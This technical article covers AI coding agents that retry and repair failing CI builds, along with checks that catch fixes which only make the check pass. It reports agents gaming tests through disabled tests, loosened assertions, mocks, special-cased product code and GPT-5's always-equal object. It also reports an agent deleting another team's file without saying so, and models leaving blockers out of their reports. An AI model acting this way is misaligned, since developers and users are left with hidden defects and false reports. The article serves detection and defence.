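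All these studies cover agents' pull requests in general, few of which set out to repair a failing build. Samples of rejected pull requests also leave out cases where an agent broke the build, repaired it and then got its change merged. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) summarises a study of who repairs CI failures, based on 11,771 pull requests. Fixes by agents were faster, but people were still involved in resolving the failures. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) reports that build success differs by 19 to 26 percentage points between agents, but by less than one point between pull requests that edit the pipeline's configuration and those that don't.

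### Repairing the flaky test itself

Uber's FlakyGuard edits flaky tests to stop them from failing at random. It first runs a test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, and if nothing fails, it runs the test with its neighbours another 1,000 times. It records which functions run during a failure, and a language model picks out the few that seem relevant. The model then explains the cause and edits the test. FlakyGuard sends the edit to a developer only if the edited test passes 1,000 times in a row.

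Over six months, FlakyGuard tried to repair 1,115 flaky tests and reproduced the failure in 798 of them. It produced a fix for 380, or 47.6% of those it could reproduce, and developers accepted 197 of the fixes, or 51.8%. Accepted fixes therefore covered 18% of all the tests it tried to repair. It used OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

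One test at Uber sometimes finished before a function it had started in the background. When the model could see only the test, it first tried to remove the check that the function had been called, and then made the call optional. That edit stopped the random failures, but the test would no longer notice if the call were missing. FlakyGuard found the background call in the product code and made the test wait for it. Developers told Uber's team that they didn't want fixes that weakened the test by making a call optional. They also rejected fixes that removed checks, ignored their testing helpers or were hard to read, and in some cases they had already fixed the test themselves.

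In a separate comparison on 295 reproducible flaky tests, FlakyGuard, which also sees the product code, fixed 66%, while a version that saw only the test code fixed 45%. The comparison counted any fix that passed the repeated runs, without asking developers whether they would accept it.

If a test fails in 1% of runs, an edit that fixes nothing has almost no chance of passing all 1,000 runs. If the test fails in only 0.1% of runs, each such edit has a 37% chance of passing them all.

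FlakyGuard can edit only the test, which is a serious limitation if the failures come from an intermittent defect in the product. In OpenStack's case, Nova sometimes failed to detach a storage volume, and the tool could have made the test pass only by making it tolerate the fault. *FlakyGuard* doesn't report how many of the 197 accepted fixes hid a defect in this way.

### Repairs compared with plain reruns

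None of these studies compares a rerun-and-repair loop with plain reruns on the same flaky pipeline. FlowAgent skips known flaky tests, CI-Repair-Bench leaves out flaky failures, and FlakyGuard works on tests separately from the builds they block. Ge and Zhang measured reruns but not repairs.

Their figures still allow a rough estimate of how much each method might contribute. Suppose 100 jobs fail and 11 of them are flaky, as in the pooled results from nine of Ge and Zhang's ten projects. If 71% of flaky failures pass on the first rerun, rerunning everything once clears about eight jobs. If an agent then repairs a third of the other 89, roughly the best rate with RETRACE, it clears another 29. In the flakiest of the ten projects, where 32% of failed jobs were flaky, reruns and repairs would each clear about 22. These estimates combine Java jobs with Python workflows, so the split between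 reruns and repairs in a real pipeline could be quite different.

If the agent edited the code without first rerunning the failed job, some of its apparent repairs would be phantom fixes. In the first example, it would seem to repair 37 jobs, but eight of them, about a fifth, would have passed without the edit. In the flakiest project, half of the apparent repairs would be phantom fixes.

A fair comparison would randomly assign failing builds to either plain reruns or an agent loop that can also edit code, with the same limit on pipeline runs. It would also need to follow the merged changes for some weeks and count reverts and later bug reports, since both methods can make a build pass without fixing the fault.

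## How to spot a fix that only makes the check pass

An agent can get a failing build to pass by removing the fault or by weakening the check that detects it. The tests usually sit in the same repository as the code, and the pipeline runs whatever version of both the pull request contains, so the build passes either way. An agent can also pass unchanged tests without fixing the fault, because tests cover only a few examples of what the code should do and the agent can write code that handles just those examples.

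### Seven edits that can hide a fault

Suppose the Java library from earlier promises that new entries become searchable within two seconds. Its race condition sometimes delays the third entry for longer, which makes the search test fail:

```java
@Test
void findsAllMatches() throws Exception {
    index.add("red", "reddish", "redder");
    index.awaitUpdate(2, SECONDS);
    assertEquals(3, search.find("red").size());
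}
```

Each edit below can make the test pass while users still miss results. A minus sign marks a line the agent removed, and a plus sign marks a line it added.

The agent can skip the test:

```diff
+@Disabled("flaky in CI")
 @Test
 void findsAllMatches() throws Exception {
```

Taking a test out of the required checks is fine if the team has deliberately removed the feature it covers. It can also be reasonable for a known flaky test, if someone is responsible for repairing it and it still runs elsewhere.

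It can loosen the assertion, the line that compares the result with the expected value:

```diff
-assertEquals(3, search.find("red").size());
+assertTrue(search.find("red").size() > 0);
```

A looser assertion is correct if the old one demanded something the code never promised, such as a fixed order from an unordered set.

It can swallow the exception that reports the failure:

```diff
-assertEquals(3, search.find("red").size());
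+try {
+    assertEquals(3, search.find("red").size());
+} catch (AssertionError e) {
+    log.warn("Unexpected result count", e);
+}
```

Tests often ignore one specific error during cleanup, such as a missing temporary file, but there is hardly ever a good reason to ignore a failed assertion.

A longer timeout gives the delayed entry time to arrive in the test, but users still have to wait for it:

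```diff
-index.awaitUpdate(2, SECONDS);
+index.awaitUpdate(60, SECONDS);
```

If the library made no promise about speed and the CI machine was simply slow, a longer limit would be the right fix. Sixty seconds is still a long limit, because the update could later become 30 times slower without failing the test.

The agent can also add a retry inside the test, here with an annotation from the JUnit Pioneer library:

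```diff
-@Test
+@RetryingTest(3)
 void findsAllMatches() throws Exception {
```

The pipeline's own reruns multiply these tries. With two reruns and three tries inside each run, the test gets nine chances to pass, so the chance of catching a defect that makes 80% of tries fail drops from 51% with three tries to 13% with nine. A retry makes sense when a test has to call an unreliable outside service and the product itself would retry the call. The retry should then cover only that call, not the assertion.

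Another option is to replace a real dependency with a mock, an object that returns scripted answers:

```diff
-Search search = new Search(index);
+Index fake = mock(Index.class);
+when(fake.lookup("red"))
+    .thenReturn(List.of("red", "reddish", "redder"));
+Search search = new Search(fake);
```

The test now supplies the three results itself. Mocks are useful for services such as payment providers, where every build would otherwise make real charges, as long as another test uses the real connection.

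Finally, the agent can leave the test alone and write a special case for its input into the product:

```diff
 List<String> find(String query) {
+    if (query.equals("red")) {
+        return List.of("red", "reddish", "redder");
+    }
     return index.lookup(query);
 }
```

This is legitimate only if the specification itself makes the exception, as it might for an empty query.

### Tests that no honest fix can pass

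In ordinary repairs, a person has to decide whether an edit removed the fault. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by giving agents tasks they could complete only by cheating. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a model rewrite the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right answer and a wrong one.

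Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a contradiction, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. For the harder set, 349 tasks based on real bug reports, the researchers also discarded any rewritten test that passed with the original correct patch or with no patch.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks in this set and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Cheating was much rarer on 103 self-contained algorithm problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

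On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. One test for the web framework Django required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string, so both comparisons succeeded. Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter to the product code so that the second identical call would return a different answer.

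These rates apply when cheating is the only way to pass, so they are much higher than the cheating rate in ordinary CI repairs. The nearest equivalent in CI is a wrong or outdated test, where the agent should report the conflict.

On the conflicting versions of the algorithm problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under the strict one. On the bug-report tasks, it fell only from 66% to 54%. Elastic's prompt, which set a successful build as the goal, was closer to the looser one.

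Letting the agent stop and ask for human help worked better. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bug-report tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less. The agents did only slightly worse on the ordinary tasks, so most retry loops should probably include this option.

### How often newer models cheat

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are more than a year old. The security company Gray Swan tests current models on ordinary tasks, and its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the tracker's launch in December, gives the rates for several models further down the list.

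| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models could easily change. But no plausible error would explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

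As in CI repair, the agent in these scenarios has tools, a goal and usually an automatic measure of success that it can satisfy without doing the job. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. This differs from a fix that only makes the check pass, because the agent crossed a boundary but didn't weaken a test. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't count how many involve failing tests or measure how the rates would change if the agent had several attempts.

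The table can help a team choose a model, and a team that uses one from the bottom rows should check its fixes much more carefully. But the table doesn't show what share of CI fixes hide a fault. The drop from GPT-5's 76% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't measure progress either, because *ImpossibleBench* gives the agent no honest way to pass.

*CheatBench* (2026) is less reassuring. Published in September, before the GPT-6.2 models came out, it found that frontier models were still highly prone to cheating. It counts a software task as cheated if any recorded attempt cheats, which produces higher figures than counting individual runs. For example, an agent that cheats in 4.1% of independent runs has a 19% chance of cheating at least once in five runs.

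*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six frontier models in groups of agents that shared a record of their submissions. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. A repository that merges automatically on a green build applies much the same rule.

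### Why later attempts need more scrutiny

Easy failures tend to leave a retry loop early, and this alone makes later passes less trustworthy. Suppose 100 builds have real faults. In 60 of them, each attempt has a 50% chance of removing the fault. In the other 40, the chance is 5%. In all 100, each attempt also has a 5% chance of producing a pass that hides the fault.

About 14% of the passes on the first attempt are then false. The share rises to 22% on the third attempt and 36% on the fifth because most of the builds still in the loop are hard ones. The agent is no more likely to produce a false fix on the fifth attempt than on the first. The fifth attempt adds about 2.5 real repairs and 1.4 false ones.

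Failed attempts may make an agent more inclined to cheat. Zhong and colleagues compared a single submission with up to ten, with feedback after each failure. Averaged over the models, the extra submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks, where a test is wrong, from 33% to 38%. At those rates, retrying adds more honest passes than cheats if fewer than about 38% of tasks have a wrong test. If one cheat does as much harm as eight honest repairs do good, that share must be below 7% for retrying to do more good than harm.

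#### Assertions that get weaker with each repair

In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) studied how repeated repair affects tests. They removed an assertion from each of 500 tests from 38 Java projects and asked a model to write a new one, assuming that the current code was correct. One system, ChatAssert, ran the new assertion and returned any failure to the model for repair.

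In one of their examples, a test adds a connection to a pool and should check that the pool holds one connection. The model first wrote:

```java
assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"));
```

The original check failed because it used the wrong pool name, "default". The model's first repair required only a count above zero, and it failed too. The second repair, `assertNotNull(cm)`, required only that the connection manager exist, and it passed. The model should have corrected the name and kept the original comparison.

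To measure how much fault detection such repairs lose, Li and colleagues planted small faults in the code and compared the new assertions with the original human-written ones. They scored only tests for which every method had produced a passing assertion. With the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert scored 87.5% and a single prompt without repair scored 92.8%. With GPT-5-mini, the scores were 86.3% and 91.7%. An assertion that is always true would score about 40%, because many faults crash the test before it reaches the assertion. Among the remaining faults, ChatAssert's assertions caught about a tenth fewer than the single prompt's.

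Some of that gap may come from other differences between ChatAssert and the single prompt. Assertions that first passed in later rounds were also weaker than those that passed early. This fits the explanation, but the later assertions probably belonged to harder tests.

ChatAssert still caught more faults overall because it produced more working tests. With GPT-5-mini, its total score was 61.6%, against 54.6% for the single prompt. That trade-off suits a team that wants new tests, but a team repairing a build already has the test, so it gets the weaker assertion without the benefit of more tests. Giving the model better information at the start helped more than repeated repair. Li and colleagues' own method supplied the relevant code and values from a run, and it did better than ChatAssert on both measures without any repair rounds.

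#### Repairing again or starting afresh

After a failed repair, an agent can also discard its changes and start again from the original code. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh attempts with two ways of building on earlier ones. The models wrote tests for programming-contest problems and were scored on the share of real faulty submissions their tests caught.

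The first method automatically varied the model's initial inputs. With the same number of candidates, fresh attempts scored 6 to 19 percentage points higher. The variations had looked much better when only one accepted program supplied the expected answers, partly because many of the new inputs broke the rules of the problem. The second method let the model revise its tests over three rounds with feedback. Compared with fresh attempts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 6.1 points lower and Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.7 points higher.

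Liang and colleagues then repeated the three rounds with scrambled feedback, so that inputs were no longer matched with the faults they had caught. The results hardly changed. One was 6.2 points lower and the other was 3.2 points higher, so the details of the feedback seem to have mattered little, although a later test on other problems was inconclusive. This is only indirect evidence about CI repair, because both models are small and there was no existing test to weaken.

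Results for repairing code are also mixed. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) gave a model a record of how its failed program had run. This repaired 26.7% of the remaining failures on one benchmark, compared with 22.4% for fresh attempts, but only 4.9% on another, compared with 6.5%. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026), extra rounds of repair helped on a benchmark of 500 Java tests that had to change along with the code.

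Revising a fix that already works can make it worse. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced a model to keep revising its repairs of 30 small programs. After one revision, 82% of the repairs were correct, but after two only 67% were, even though 85% had been correct at some point. A loop should save each version that passes its checks, because the latest may not be the best.

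In CI, a fresh start keeps the agent from seeing its earlier cheats. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, including agents that rarely did so alone. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Vaid studied groups of agents, but a new session that finds a loosened assertion in the branch's earlier commits is in a similar position. If an attempt weakened a test, restoring the original commit before the next attempt is safer.

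### Evidence from merged code

Coding agents seem to treat tests fairly well in pull requests that get merged. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, 18,375 of which showed signs of a coding agent. Among pull requests of similar size in the same repository, those with signs of an agent had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting them. They were also more likely to add tests, and when they modified an existing test, they more often added an assertion.

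This is good evidence that agents aren't removing tests from Java projects on a large scale. It can't show what agents propose before review, because reviewers have already rejected or corrected the worst proposals. Suppose agents propose deleting a test in 8% of pull requests and people in 4%. If reviewers have 70% of the agents' deletions undone before merging, but only 20% of the people's, deletions remain in 2.4% of the agents' pull requests and 3.2% of the people's. Agents would then look more careful in the merged code, although they proposed deletions twice as often.

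Most of these pull requests also had nothing to do with repairing a failed build, so the agents had less reason to touch a failing test. A special case in the product code wouldn't count as a test change. Changing fewer tests also isn't always better. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour.

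Evidence about proposals is more limited. In one example at Google, developers rejected a FlowAgent proposal that disabled a test. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 45 of which a language model labelled as test tampering. The reports are unverified and people post only what they notice, so the 45 reports show that users run into this problem but can't be used to estimate how often.

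Mocks may be a more common problem. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. They found mocks by searching the names in the code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", and this classified 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand correctly.

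Despite its title, the study counts mocks without judging whether each one was excessive. Agents may also make larger commits, which have more room for a mock, or work more often in projects that already use many. Hora and Robbes suggest telling agents in their configuration files when to mock. In a retry loop, the narrower case to look for is a mock that replaces the component that was failing.

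### Checks on a proposed fix

These checks are ordered roughly from least to most work. No single check covers all seven edits. They work only if the original failure was real, since a flaky test may have passed by luck.

#### Protect the test files

The pipeline can restore the test files to their state before the agent's first edit and then run the tests. In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, this was particularly effective with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and agents still did well on ordinary tasks. Completely hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made agents worse at honest repairs. Hiding tests would be impractical in CI because the agent needs to know what failed.

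The protected files should include test helpers and any configuration that selects which tests run. Otherwise the agent can leave a test intact and exclude it from the build. Protecting files doesn't stop the agent from adding special cases or using tricks such as GPT-5's object that equals any string. It also blocks necessary updates when a developer has deliberately changed what the code does. The agent can then propose the new test separately for a person to approve.

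A second agent can also write the tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests without seeing the repair, and another edits the code but can't change those tests. After both agents were trained for their roles, the system solved 72.6% of tasks in a standard benchmark, 11.4 percentage points more than the original system without such tests. The training accounts for an unknown part of that gain, and both agents can still misread the task in the same way.

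#### Compare the tests that ran

Most test tools can list every test with its result, so the lists from before and after an edit can be compared. If 1,000 tests ran before the edit, and 999 passed and one was skipped afterwards, somebody should look at the skipped test. Comparing names is better than comparing totals, because an agent may delete one test and add another, leaving the total unchanged. This comparison takes almost no computing, but it finds only tests that were removed or no longer run, and misses a loosened assertion because that test still runs.

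#### Run the old tests on the new code

If the agent is allowed to edit tests, the pipeline can run the original tests against the agent's new product code. If the original version of a test fails but the edited version passes, the difference needs an explanation. The edit may be legitimate, for example because the developer meant to change an expected value. If the defect is intermittent, the original test may need several runs before it fails again.

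The pipeline can also run the new test on the old code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses this comparison to score tests that an agent writes to reproduce a bug, and gives no credit to a test that passes with and without the patch. If an edited CI test passes on the faulty code, it no longer detects the fault. The comparison doesn't help if the product code was right and only the test was out of date.

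If the agent adds a special case to the code just to satisfy the test, the old test still passes, so the pipeline should also run tests that the agent didn't use while making the repair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which patches passed the tests the agent could see but failed others that the researchers had withheld.

#### Inject known faults

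*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) points out that a test suite can run every line of a program and still catch almost no faults. Mutation testing checks for this by planting small faults in the product code, such as dropping the last search result, and counting how many the tests detect. If the edited test detects fewer planted faults than the original did, the agent has weakened it.

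Planting a fault also exposes mocks and special cases. After either edit, the search test no longer uses the real index, so it misses a fault planted there. The method doesn't expose longer timeouts or added retries, because a typical planted fault is present in every run. The test fails on all three tries and appears as strong as before.

The table shows three of the checks applied to the search test, assuming that the original fault recurs when the old test runs and that the planted faults change the number of results.

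| Edit | Compare the tests that ran | Old test on new code | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Loosened assertion | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Swallowed exception | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Longer timeout | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Retry inside the test | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Mocked dependency | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
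| Special case | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

Mutation testing takes more work than the other checks. Each planted fault needs its own test run, and some faults make no practical difference to the program, so a person may have to sort through the ones the tests missed. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), this work often outweighs the small amount of computing needed to plant the faults. A team can limit this work by planting faults only in code that the edited test executes.

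Mutation testing also measures a test against what the code does now, which may be wrong. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers planted faults in pull requests and had language models write tests for the faulty code. The tests treated a fault as correct 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they exposed one. Such a test could get an excellent mutation score by detecting many further changes, but it would also fail if someone fixed the original fault.

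#### Compare the diff with the task

A second model can give an initial opinion on whether the edit does what the task required. It needs the task, the original error and the full diff. Zhong and colleagues tried this on runs they knew to be cheats. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the algorithm problems. On the bug-report tasks, Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50%, and Opus 4 57% to 65%. Current models would probably do better, but they would also be reviewing more capable agents.

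In one of the missed cases, a plausible explanation misled the reviewing model. The task was to stop Django's MySQL code from using two outdated setting names. The altered test required the old name to take priority over the new one, and Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility. The reviewing model accepted the explanation, although the edit contradicted the task. A team could withhold the agent's explanation from the reviewing model, at least until it has given its first verdict.

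If the loop continues after a cheat is rejected, the agent may cheat again. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. The next attempt should therefore start from the original code, and a second rejection is a good reason to call a person.

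## How to keep infrastructure faults visible

Unlike an agent's edit, a rerun leaves no diff to review, and once the build passes, hardly anyone has a reason to open the failed run's log. This is harmless if a single download stalled. But if the package server is getting slower every week, each successful rerun makes it less likely that someone will report the problem and get the server repaired.

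### A package server that gets worse every week

Suppose a company has 20 repositories that together run 1,000 builds a week, and every build downloads packages from the same internal server. A fault in the server causes the share of runs that time out to double each week. An agent in each repository follows the retry budget from earlier, which allows four reruns after a network error, ten minutes apart. If each run times out independently, a build stays red only when all five runs time out.

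| Week | Runs that time out | Builds whose first run fails | Reruns | Builds that fail all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 4% | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 80 | 87 | 0 |
| 5 | 16% | 160 | 190 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 32% | 320 | 466 | 3 |
| 7 | 64% | 640 | 1,480 | 107 |

By week 6, first-run failures have risen from 10 a week to 320, but the agents have asked a person for help only three or four times in total. Those few requests are easy to overlook because most companies have other red builds. In week 7, the agents need help with 107 builds. A week later, the server would stop working and rerunning builds would not help.

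No single agent gets much warning. In week 3 the average repository has two timeouts, up from one every two weeks, and nearly all of them clear on the first rerun. The lost time is also hard to notice, because the 466 reruns in week 6 add up to 78 hours of waiting but only about 15 minutes for each affected build. If the server times out because it has too many requests, the reruns make the fault worse by adding more. In week 7 the pipelines run 2,480 times to complete 1,000 builds.

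Real timeouts tend to come in bursts, so some builds would fail all five runs earlier than the table suggests. An outage of several hours would use up the whole budget and bring in a person the same day. Reruns are therefore more likely to hide a slow decline than a sudden outage.

An agent's edit can hide the fault even more thoroughly. Elastic's agent sometimes worked around problems, and if a workaround keeps the build from using the faulty server, even the first-run failures stop.

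### Shared faults in OpenStack

OpenStack's projects inherit many of their CI jobs from common definitions, so one fault can make builds fail in many projects at once. Xiao and colleagues collected code reviews from 649 projects over the year to June 2024 and looked for builds that had both failed and passed on the same version of a change. They found 29,911 flaky builds in 1,651 different jobs. The 371 jobs that were flaky in more than one project produced 18,353 of these builds, or 61%. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as the other 1,280 jobs produced, but the ratio is 1.6.

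Flakiness in shared jobs affected 378 projects, about 55% of those that use OpenStack's main CI system. In 2020, the count was 52 projects. But the count seems to be a running total, which can't fall, so the increase is weak evidence that the problem is getting worse.

If the 201 failures from the Nova fault described earlier were evenly spread over the 16 projects, each project had about one a month. An agent working in one project would see an occasional failure that goes away on a rerun. It couldn't tell that 15 other projects had the same problem unless it could search their builds or the bug tracker.

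Xiao and colleagues read the logs, review comments and bug reports for 110 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others, to find out why. Studying such tests is a good way to find faults outside the test, because the same test works elsewhere. Temporary events played a part in 98 of the 110 cases (89%). A server was down in 25 cases, a resource was unavailable in 21, and the network caused problems in 14. Dependencies and configuration each played a part in 23 cases, and some tests had more than one cause.

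The paper calls the temporary events "race conditions in CI", but a storage server that is down isn't a race condition in the usual sense. The 89% figure doesn't apply to flaky tests in general, because the selection favours causes outside the test. Jobs failed more often between their first and last recorded flaky failure than before or after, which is consistent with temporary outages. Some of that difference would appear even without outages, because the failures themselves define the period.

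Xiao and colleagues also contacted 833 developers and received 15 usable answers. Ten of these developers had seen flakiness that spanned projects. One was less likely to work on it because that meant involving several teams, and another, a newcomer who found it hard to get help, usually asked for a rerun. When projects share a fault, each has a reason to leave it to the others, and an agent that clears the failure within minutes makes that easier.

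### Obstacles missing from the agent's report

Recent results from OpenAI suggest that a team can't safely rely on the agent to report such faults, even though the agent has read the error. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the problem, titled "Blocker Deception".

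GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, so a low cheating rate doesn't guarantee complete reports. Agents may be even less likely to mention a timeout that disappeared on a rerun, because the task succeeded and the timeout no longer seems important.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. A team that calls a model from its own script probably won't get those instructions and should write its own, such as "List every command that failed, even if a later attempt succeeded, with the error message and what you did next." Instructions don't rule out omissions, so the pipeline still needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent.

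### More tests and more builds

Agents may also be adding new flaky tests. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched Python test files for code that often makes tests flaky, such as random values, fixed delays, file access and calls to the system clock. The 179,732 files from agents' pull requests averaged 0.435 of these indicators each, compared with 0.301 for the 24,941 files from people's pull requests. A random sample of agents' files, the same size as the human set, averaged 0.41.

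Random values and clock calls accounted for the largest part of the gap, followed by file access. People used fixed delays slightly more often than agents did.

These indicators mark only candidates for flakiness, since a test that opens a file, for example, is often stable. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a second stage, in which they would run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times, but they report no results from it. The human set may also contain more files with little test code to search, since the search program recognised assertions in only 7% of its files, compared with 16% of the agents' files. The study gives a team a reason to rerun new tests several times before merging them, but it doesn't establish that agents write flakier tests.

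The evidence that agents put more load on the pipeline is clearer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's CI job volume grew 25-fold in six months. Anthropic uses a service that identifies which tests a change could affect, so that CI can skip the rest. The company patched this service three times before finding a lasting solution. Galbraith (2026), in *CI is changing*, explains that the service couldn't keep up with the number of jobs, so Anthropic often reran tests unnecessarily. Galbraith's company sells faster CI, but the explanation fits Anthropic's account.

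Other companies describe similar growth:

- Datadog attributes a roughly tenfold rise in its Git traffic to coding agents. As this and other load grew, its CI runs took longer and outages lasting several hours became more frequent.
- A team featured on LeadDev saw the pipeline volume of its main repository more than quadruple at its peak, while its computing capacity grew by 7%.
- At one AI lab, daily merges rose from 2,500 in the spring to more than 30,000 by September, and engineers had to replace Git across the whole codebase, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*.

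None of these accounts separates reruns from first runs, so it isn't clear how much of the load comes from retry loops. But overloaded services time out more often, and agents that respond to timeouts with reruns add to the load.

### A record of every first failure

The pipeline should record each first failure itself, before an agent starts work. The agent can then add the cause it found and the action it took. For one of the timeouts in the example above, the finished record might look like this:

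| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First failure | Test job, build 4182, 3 March, 14:06 |
| Error | Connection to the package server timed out |
| Tests completed before the failure | None |
| Cause | Package server, judged by the agent from the log |
| Action | One rerun after ten minutes, no edit |
| Result | Passed |
| Ticket | Package server timeouts, owned by the build tools team |

If the agent leaves the cause blank, the failure should count as unexplained, even if the rerun passed. Otherwise "flaky" becomes the default label for failures that nobody investigated.

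The pipeline should also copy the relevant error lines immediately, because logs often disappear. Some OpenStack test logs last a month or less. Xiao and colleagues downloaded review data every day but obtained test results for only 3,369 of the 29,911 flaky builds, partly because logs had disappeared.

A record of failures can't show tests that have stopped running. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how a colleague noticed one evening that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a setting that turns part of a system on or off) that somebody had switched on that morning. Comparing the lists of tests that ran, as when checking a proposed fix, would also reveal such a gap.

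#### Group the failures by cause

Teams should group failures by cause across all repositories, not by test or job name. Otherwise, a fault in one package server could appear under 20 different job names. Text patterns like those used at TELUS can do much of this sorting without a language model, so the agent only has to sort the errors that no pattern matches.

The team can then set an alert on first-run failures in each group. If ten timeouts a week is normal and they occur independently, a week with 20 or more would happen by chance about once every five or six years. In the package-server example, an alert set at 20 has a roughly even chance of going off in week 2 and will almost certainly go off in week 3. The team would then have about four weeks to repair the server before the agents began asking for help in large numbers. Real timeouts come in bursts, so the alert would go off more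 often than this calculation suggests, but a burst of 20 timeouts is probably worth investigating anyway.

The alert should take the number of builds into account. If weekly builds increase 25-fold and 1% of first runs still time out, the weekly count of timeouts rises from 10 to 250 although the server is no less reliable. In a week with fewer builds, the count can stay flat even though the failure rate has risen.

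Anthropic's on-call agent has a broader view than an agent confined to one repository because it reads alerts, metrics, logs and incident channels. A related agent posts a company-wide report so that engineers can check whether CI has a known problem before they merge. Fixed rules trigger the alerts. In one example from Anthropic, the agent calls a person if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes and no known deployment is under way. Anything less serious goes into a file of lessons that the agent reads before each new investigation.

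The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Anthropic, which sells the product behind the agent, acknowledges that this analysis is sometimes wrong but gives no error rate. The file of lessons could also go out of date, as one of Holloran's rules did.

#### Open one ticket, with an owner

An alert should open one ticket for the whole group of failures and assign it to someone who can fix the cause, which for the package server is the team that runs it. Twenty separate tickets for the repository teams would hide the pattern again, and none of those teams could fix the server.

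The owner should close the ticket only when the first-run failure rate has returned to normal. Green builds aren't enough, since nearly all the builds in the example stayed green until week 7.

GitLab's *Flaky tests management and processes* shows how easily a team can retry failed jobs without recording the failures. If a failure seems unrelated to the change, the developer looks for an existing issue about the test, but the published steps don't add anything to the record in either case. If there is an issue, the developer retries the job and hopes for a pass. If there isn't, the steps are to "wonder if this is flaky and retry the job".

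GitLab therefore began experimenting with automatically opening a merge request (its name for a pull request) to quarantine a very flaky test. The group that owns the test reviews the request and discusses whether the test is still useful. If the test is badly disrupting the main branch, a central team can merge the request without waiting for the review. The linked issue then appears in the group's weekly report, and a dashboard shows how many quarantined tests each group has. The group has to get the test running again or remove it.

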